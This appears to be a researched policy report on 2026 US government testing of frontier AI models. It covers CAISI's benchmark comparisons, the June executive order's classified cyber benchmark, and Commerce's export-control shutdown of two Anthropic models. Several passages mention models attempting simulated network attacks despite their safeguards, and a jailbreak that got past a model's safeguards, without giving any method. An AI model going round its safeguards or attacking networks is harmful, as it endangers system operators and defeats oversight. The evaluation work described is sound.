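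Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results broadly fit the first claim, but the second goes beyond them because CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, DeepSeek. NIST announced no restriction on DeepSeek with the report, so the report's immediate effect was to warn potential customers.

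On 1 May 2026 CAISI published results for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows some of them, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, alongside scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
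| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined capability score | All five domains | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculates the combined score using item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model with higher ability has a better chance. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together, then converts θ to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success.

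GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 on this scale, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI also plotted leading models' scores against their release dates and concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the US frontier.

The eight-month figure is an average across subjects, and the gap varies widely among them. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved fewer than half as many hacking puzzles. CAISI weighted its five domains equally, but an official who cared mainly about cyberattacks could reasonably weight them differently.

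DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with US models that were only about two months old. To guard against bias in its comparison, CAISI chose its overall set of benchmarks before seeing results, included two that developers were unlikely to have trained on, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. On some tests, CAISI capped the amount of text models could process. It said its limits and set-up probably explain why its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

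In the same report, CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, CAISI had found a US model that was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best. CAISI published the new result even though it did not fit Lutnick's message about American dominance.

In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They disabled system-level safeguards on the US models used for comparison. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

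The testers also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways, since nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

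Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's files. Companies could use the warning to prepare, but CAISI had no way to delay the release.

### Budget and staff

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. According to Transformer, CAISI had about $15 million in 2026 because it also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal government technology. A loan is easier to spend on computing or temporary help than on permanent staff.

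CAISI has a strong technical reputation, though its British counterpart has several times the money and staff. Transformer describes CAISI's experts as widely regarded among the best in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But the small team has to choose what to test, because any of the five companies with agreements may submit a new frontier model, and CAISI must also assess Chinese models, write guidelines and represent the United States in international discussions on standards.

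### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became CAISI's director on a Monday in April 2026. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. According to the Post's account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House acted after realising that he had worked at Anthropic.

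The Commerce Department's version was milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported for the conservative news site The Daily Signal that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had chosen to go in another direction. Her sources said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. The two versions differ on whether he had started work and who made the decision, but neither includes any complaint about his technical ability.

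His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had recently advised Commerce's deputy secretary. He resigned after three months. The department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's announcement in May had called Fall simply "CAISI Director", but NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had reportedly spent the weeks before the resignation looking at candidates for the permanent post, which fits the official's account.

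A Commerce spokesperson said Raman became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run NIST (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). In August, a congressman's letter cited reports that a permanent director was still several weeks away, but there was still none in November. CAISI therefore had a director who was temporary or also ran another agency during the summer's disputes over Anthropic's models, the completion of the testing framework and the signing of the Accord.

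### The pause in publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into practice. The officials reportedly included Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director. His post gave him no power to command a Commerce agency, so if the report is right, he must have had the department's cooperation or the president's support.

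The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials also complained that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Her quoted reply did not address the pause.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because attackers could use a detailed report on an unreleased model to learn what it is good at and which safeguards fail. But without published results, companies and researchers cannot check CAISI's methods, and the public cannot tell whether officials ignored a warning.

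The pause was partial. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and NIST lists the assessment on CAISI's web page. The Kimi K3 results followed in July. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or the instruction may have concerned only American ones. CAISI was not publishing separate reports on American models before June either, so it is hard to tell what it withheld because of the pause. In November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, though Scale's release of the chemistry benchmark in October is at least a partial exception.

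At least one senator wrote about the missing reports before August, the date the Associated Press gives for Congress's questions. On 26 June, Republican Ted Budd (2026) asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's part in testing and wanted the two agencies to work together. He also argued that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and sent Lutnick only a copy, which suggests he thought the decision was up to the White House.

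In a letter dated 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify by 1 September the changes of director, the removal of the web page on the testing agreements and the halt in publication. Khanna cites public reporting that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The claim about Fall is doubtful, since the department said he had resigned, and Khanna says so earlier in the letter.

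Khanna complained more specifically that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had directed it to publish where appropriate. The June pause cannot fully explain this, because the report on DeepSeek V4 came out more than five weeks before the Journal's story and its published findings covered only capability and cost.

### Reporting to the White House

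The administration asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials whose account the Associated Press published in November. The AP did not name the office or say whether it can see results early, choose which models CAISI tests, or approve reports. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. For example, if CAISI found that a model from a company friendly to the president gave dangerous help with biology, White House staff who heard first could press the company to fix it, but could also keep the result quiet. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for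 secrecy. In his view, this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI result. The stronger evidence of political influence comes from Burns's removal and the pause in publication, both of which came months before the new arrangement was reported. CAISI was also never independent as a court or a central bank is. It belongs to a department whose secretary serves the president, and NIST says its official duties include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That duty may make CAISI hesitate to publish results that foreign regulators could use against US companies.

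Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this argument some support. CAISI had tested a disputed model, but people with better access to the president shaped the outcome. Direct contact with the White House could have gotten CAISI's results to those people sooner, if its staff could report bad news without losing their jobs.

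The argument about money is weaker. The White House can ask for a larger budget, but Congress decides how much to appropriate, and members of both parties have objected to how the administration has handled CAISI's reports.

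## How does the June 2026 executive order divide the work among agencies?

The June order put security agencies and the Treasury in charge of reviewing AI models that can hack, rather than the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. A developer can refuse to submit its model, but the NSA director can still designate the model a covered frontier model.

### Earlier drafts

Before Trump signed the order, officials were arguing over who should test models. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about models such as Mythos, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. The office was also discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to two anonymous sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

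In May, plans for the order appeared to favour having intelligence agencies test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The article cites a Washington Post report that these agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the evaluations.

The signed order was a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn, according to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. One draft would have asked developers to submit covered models up to 90 days before public release. The final order cut the period to 30 days, after industry representatives argued that a longer one would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

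### Who designs the review and who advises

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the secretaries of the treasury, war and homeland security 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. The secretary of war acts through the NSA director, and the secretary of homeland security through the CISA director.

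The executive order gives both the benchmark and the framework to the three departments jointly. The Congressional Research Service lists the lead agency first for each task, naming the NSA for the benchmark and the Treasury for the framework. That is a plausible guess at how the departments would share the work, but the executive order does not rank them.

The departments had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science assistant and the commerce secretary. The chief of staff took part "through the National Cyber Director", and the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. This wording may help explain how Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, could put the order into practice even though it gave him only a consulting role. When he commented on a draft of the framework, he was formally conveying the chief of staff's views, which a department would be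 less willing to ignore than his own.

Section 3 does not mention the Energy Department or the director of national intelligence, so they can join only if the three departments bring them in as "other agencies" where appropriate. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for technical work such as building a benchmark.

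Most of the rest of the order is about defending computer systems. For example, the Pentagon had 30 days to start strengthening its networks, and CISA had 30 days to issue directives to civilian agencies. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### The classified benchmark and the threshold

A model becomes a covered frontier model when its result on the benchmark reaches a set threshold. The benchmark's tasks and the threshold are secret, and the order contains no other definition of the term.

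The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The list leaves out the Treasury and Commerce, so both departments help design the benchmark but have no guaranteed say in which models it covers. This applies to Commerce even if CAISI has already tested the model.

The order does not make entirely clear what the NSA director determines. It first directs the departments to set the threshold and share assessments with developers "as appropriate", then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. This could mean setting the threshold, judging whether a particular model passes it, or both.

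Readers have interpreted the sentence differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that one official both sets the standard and applies it, and objects to this arrangement, which has no outside experts to catch mistakes. According to Budd's June letter to the White House, the three agencies set the threshold together, and the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers.

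The difference could matter if the agencies disagreed. For example, the NSA might want a low threshold so that it could examine more models, while the Treasury might worry that this would delay tools that banks need. The Treasury could insist on a higher threshold if the departments set it jointly, but the NSA director would not have to consult the Treasury if he sets it alone.

### Access for up to 30 days

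The government's access period of up to 30 days ends when the first trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then gave hospitals and banks another 30, the public would get the model after 60 days. News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe the access period instead as a period before public release.

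Agencies can use the time to look for ways attackers could misuse the model and to learn how it could help network defenders. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to find some risks.

The order requires protections for the developer, including rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, cybersecurity and how the government may use the model. These protections matter because an unreleased model is valuable to foreign spies and competitors. The Congressional Research Service noted that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target, and that companies might face more probing questions about their training data and model design.

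*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the period.

### A hypothetical model, day by day

The table follows an imaginary American company that has nearly finished training a model and suspects the model is very good at hacking. Apart from the 30-day maximum, the order sets no timetable for reviewing a model, so the other dates are invented.

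| Day | What happens | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company asks the government whether its model would be covered | Yes, it does not have to ask |
| 3 | Officials request access to run the classified benchmark | Yes, but they could still test the model once it is on sale |
| 10 | The NSA director designates the model as covered | No |
| 12 | The company gives agencies access for 30 days | Yes, or it can offer less time |
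| 20 | Testers find a weak safeguard and ask the company to repair it | Yes |
| 30 | Officials and the company discuss which trusted partners should get the model | Yes, it can choose partners alone |
| 42 | The company releases the model to those partners | It needs no approval, and can refuse a request to wait |
| 60 | The company releases the model to the public | It needs no approval, and can refuse a request to wait |

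On day 10 the company has no choice. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the NSA makes the designation using a benchmark that developers can't see or contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). Under the order, the company may not learn its model's score.

The designation creates no legal duty by itself, but it could still affect the company, for example if customers heard that the NSA considered the model dangerous, or if officials cited the result when using another law to restrict it.

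Day 42 is also uncertain in practice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies extending them or what happens when they run out. She proposes letting developers release a model when time runs out unless the government invokes a specific legal power. The order already comes close to this, because section 3 does not authorise mandatory approval. But a company could give up some of its freedom in an access agreement, and the terms of any such agreements are not public.

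Critics from different political camps doubt that developers can really refuse. In a 26 June post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy institute, called the programme an involuntary approval system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made a similar argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Both cite the June restriction on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

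Both events happened before the framework was final, so they are better evidence of pressure from officials than of how the review works. They still give developers a reason to cooperate, because a company that refuses cannot be sure that officials will leave it alone later.

### What each agency contributes

The NSA knows how skilled attackers break into computer networks, partly because it does so itself to collect intelligence, so it can write tests based on methods that a civilian agency may never have seen. It can also test models on networks that outsiders cannot reach.

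In one such test before late June, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used Mythos to look for flaws in highly secure government systems, and it found some within hours, an anonymous official said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit the flaws that quickly.

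Democratic Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming version at a hearing on 11 June. Citing General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, he said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA declined to comment. Finding a flaw is easier than using it to break in, so the two accounts describe different levels of danger, and no public report establishes which is right.

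The NSA gets much of its technical expertise on models from its AI Security Center. The center is advising a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command on how to run commercial models safely on top-secret networks, according to a Politico report summarised in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The NSA is therefore likely to be a customer for some of the models it assesses.

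CISA contributes its relationships with the operators of important systems such as power grids and hospitals. If a model proved good at attacking the control software of water plants, the NSA could measure that ability, but CISA would be better placed to find out which plants use the software and how soon they could fix it. Under section 2 of the order, CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

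In late April, the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Five weeks later, the order gave CISA a role in designing a benchmark for such models.

The Treasury has little obvious experience of testing AI models but works closely with banks, which are attractive targets because attackers can steal money from them directly. The Treasury can tell the other agencies which failures would spread through the financial system. A flaw that stops payments between hundreds of banks matters more than one that stops a single bank's website for an hour.

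The Energy Department oversees the laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons, so its scientists can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one. These judgements often depend on classified information. But the order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so the nuclear judgements don't affect which models are covered.

### Overlap with CAISI

In May, PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* described CAISI as the government's primary point of contact for the AI industry. The June order did not remove this role, but it also did not specify which office should receive a developer's model. It refers only to giving access to "the Federal Government".

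The two mandates overlap most clearly when a developer has an unreleased model that may be good at hacking. CAISI can test it under its agreement with the company, and the NSA and its partners can test it under the June order. It is unclear whether a company that has submitted its model to CAISI must submit it again under the order, or whether the NSA accepts CAISI's results.

The overlap is smaller outside hacking, because section 3 does not cover the rest of CAISI's work. A company whose model is skilled at both hacking and biology might therefore deal with the NSA about the hacking risk and CAISI about the biological one.

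Some duplication could be useful. If CAISI's unclassified tests and the NSA's classified ones gave very different results, officials would have a reason to check both. But the same engineers at a company might have to support both sets of testers in the weeks before a release, and the company would not know which advice to follow if the two agencies disagreed.

### Testing duties under NSPM-11

NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days after the order, mainly covers AI that the military and intelligence agencies buy or build for themselves, while section 3 of the June order covers models that companies plan to release. The table lists the testing and security duties from the text the White House published. The dates are based on the memorandum's deadlines of 90 and 120 days.

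| Duty | Responsible officials | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for computing resources, including a test range for national security uses of AI | Science assistant and the director of the Office of Management and Budget | 3 September 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing and verifying AI | Secretary of war, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
| Joint strategy on AI risks, with basic security practices | Director of national intelligence, secretary of war and NSA director | 3 October 2026 |
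| Partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI | Secretaries of war and energy, director of national intelligence and NSA director | 3 October 2026 |

The partnerships with companies most resemble CAISI's work. They may include joint red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers, and help with vetting company staff. One aim is to stop "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. The NSA takes part through the AI Security Center. Under the memorandum, agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", which suggests that its drafters expected several agencies to approach the same developers.

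The science assistant and the national cyber director review the testing methods before any publication. No version appears to have been published by early December.

NSPM-11 does not repeat the testing roles that Biden's October 2024 memorandum gave CAISI and the Energy Department. CAISI's role as primary contact now seems to rest on the Commerce Department's own decisions. The Energy Department keeps its expertise and its general legal powers, but neither of Trump's June documents specifically directs it to test commercial models for nuclear risks.

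*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains two differing assessments of the change. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that Biden had sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, while Trump was bringing testing inside the security agencies and making it a term of their contracts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" in the policies for those agencies.

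Nguyen's description fits the models that the security agencies buy, because the agencies can refuse to sign a contract if a model fails. It is less accurate for models that have not yet been released to the public. CAISI kept its testing agreements with five companies after June, and companies do not need a Pentagon contract to sell a model to the public.

### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on Saturday 1 August. The following Monday, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was complete and said that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day. The White House would not say who had already seen the text, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

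Three anonymous sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, which customers can use but not download, according to a summary in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). They also said that models under review stay in secure environments and that the developers' own employees face limits on using them during the 30 days.

The reported limit on employees would be a significant burden on a developer, because AI companies use their newest models to write software and improve the next ones. The limit goes beyond anything in the order's text. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it is a strict rule or a precaution that companies can negotiate.

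People familiar with the matter also told Politico that the review would cover only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The exemption would spare smaller companies the expense of a review. But price is a poor guide to hacking ability, since a cheap model released next year may match an expensive one from this year.

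The White House told major developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models. On the same day, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption supports that goal but leaves out the models that are hardest to control after release. A company can switch off a closed model or repair its safeguards, but it cannot recall files that people have downloaded.

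Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency was in extensive talks with leading developers, but that Kosiba did not name the companies. Access to all models would go further than the framework the anonymous sources described. The NSA may want this access partly to use the models itself, since ExecutiveGov presented the talks as a way for the agency to acquire the best AI technology faster.

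The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed the remaining unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. One was whether developers in the programme may share their models with foreign governments, which could affect testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. No published version had been found by early December. CNA's report on the White House statement of 3 December covers the Accord but does not mention the framework.

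### Arguments for and against secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Its tasks may show which attack methods the NSA knows and which flaws it has found but not reported. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to fail them and so avoid designation.

Semafor's Reed Albergotti argued in August that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the White House is not hiding a reliable safety test from the public. He thought the real purpose of the framework was to give the government an early look at new models, which could help it attack and defend computer networks. A government would want to keep that advantage private. But he accepted that secret tests do not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or cars that way.

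If Albergotti is right about the purpose, the public has more reason to want to see the rules. The order describes the access period as part of a programme for security and innovation, and does not mention using submitted models for attacks. It requires limits on how the government uses a model, but those limits may be in the unpublished framework or in private agreements, so outsiders cannot check them.

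De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but argues that the procedure should be public. She compares this approach with export controls, where the government has long kept its assessment methods secret but published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. For AI, she suggests publishing the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review, and yearly figures on how many models the agencies reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

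A public threshold would also have weaknesses. Biden's 2023 order based its threshold on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can know in advance. De Mooy points out that developers can stay just under such a limit or improve a model after training with methods that need little computing. She would therefore use the threshold only to identify models for closer testing. This would let the NSA keep its benchmark secret while giving developers some warning.

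The Center for American Progress is more worried about favouritism. It argues that a president could secretly delay one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one, or give one political party early access. There is no public evidence that either has happened under the framework, but a company's customers and members of Congress would find it hard to notice if it did, because they have no published rules to compare the decision with.

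Secrecy is much easier to justify for the benchmark than for the framework. Semafor reports that the White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies most able to exploit its details already know something about them. Publishing the length of a review, the grounds for extending it or the name of the office that receives models would reveal little about how the NSA breaks into networks.

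Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the NSA director wrongly designated a model, its developer might not know the score or the threshold. De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation and be able to appeal to another authority. The June order provides no appeal, and under its final section it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

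## How did Commerce come to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technical information. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. Lutnick lifted the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic changed its safeguards and made commitments to the government.

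### Export licences and letters to single companies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, civilian products and technology that also have military uses. BIS, the department's export-control agency, does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which specify the items that need a licence for each destination. A company that wants to ship an advanced chip to a restricted country applies to BIS, and the state, defence and energy departments review the application.

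BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to US firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The government does not publish the letters, but public rules often follow them. Issuing a letter is faster than making an ordinary licensing decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that other departments do not have to sign off on the letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

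Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague has exported them to China. A "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and the term also covers organisations incorporated abroad, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

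### Earlier rules on model weights and remote use

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model, so sending the weights to a server abroad resembles an ordinary export of technology. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of some closed models.

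The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as gone, while Andrew Reddie writes that BIS does not currently enforce the rule's licence requirement for weights (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Either way, BIS was not applying any rule on weights in June 2026.

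The Diffusion Rule would not have settled the Anthropic case anyway, because customers of a closed model send questions and get answers over the internet without ever receiving its weights. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. The opinions were still on the BIS website in summer 2026. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access.

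### The authority Lutnick cited

Commerce did not publish its letter to Anthropic, but Reuters saw a copy on 15 June and Bloomberg published the text the next day, so the legal basis is public. Lutnick signed the letter himself and addressed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

He cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters Commerce had never used this power. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

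Lutnick required a licence for exports of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's article in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply.

In his letter, Lutnick named the risk from foreign military intelligence but gave no evidence for it and did not explain how the models would help such services. He may have been thinking of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, which would be useful to foreign spies as well as criminals.

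### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work.

The US government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had also received the government's approval to deploy the model. No official has publicly confirmed that approval, which no law required.

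According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, the White House then became alarmed that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models and that users had, in limited cases, found ways around the safeguards of public models. Few details of the unauthorised access are public, and Anthropic's accounts of the dispute mention only the safeguards.

The report on safeguards came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone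 call".

Officials contacted Anthropic on 12 June, the day of the letter. A White House official said they had asked the NSA to look at Amazon's findings and believed they had "proof", according to press reports summarised in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*. According to the same anonymous accounts, officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

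An official also told Axios that the administration had tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" the models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. This account seems to conflict with the claim that the government had approved the launch. Both could be true if the official was referring to the calls on 12 June, when Fable 5 had already been public for three days.

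Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. That evening it disabled both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it was complying but disagreed with the decision.

### Why a nationality rule closed the models to everyone

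A clinic in Ohio might have 200 employees, three of them Canadian nurses on work visas, and record-keeping software that sends every employee's questions to Fable 5 through one account. Anthropic sees the account and the questions, but not who typed them. If Anthropic leaves the account open, one of the nurses will soon use the model, and under Lutnick's reading of the law Anthropic will have made an unlicensed export to Canada. If it closes the account, the other 197 employees lose the model too.

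Blocking foreign internet addresses would not solve this, because the nurses are in Ohio. The clinic could vouch for its American staff, but Anthropic would need the same assurance from every business customer, and proof of status from every individual user. The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

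Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic already knew which organisations they worked for. But a bank or power company with access might employ foreign engineers. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including any needed to repair the safeguards.

With more time, Anthropic might have reopened the models to customers it had checked. Reddie says shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. Still, Anthropic faced criminal penalties for mistakes and had no working nationality check, so the shutdown was an understandable way to comply on a Friday evening.

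### The negotiations and the return of each model

On 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. A source told Reuters that Lutnick was also holding regular calls with the company. Officials wanted assurances that nobody could use the models against the United States, while Anthropic wanted to restore access.

The table shows the dates for each model.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
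|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables it worldwide | Anthropic disables it worldwide |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | Lutnick drops the licence requirement for listed organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Returns for users worldwide | Already back at selected US organisations; Anthropic is still arranging wider access with the government |

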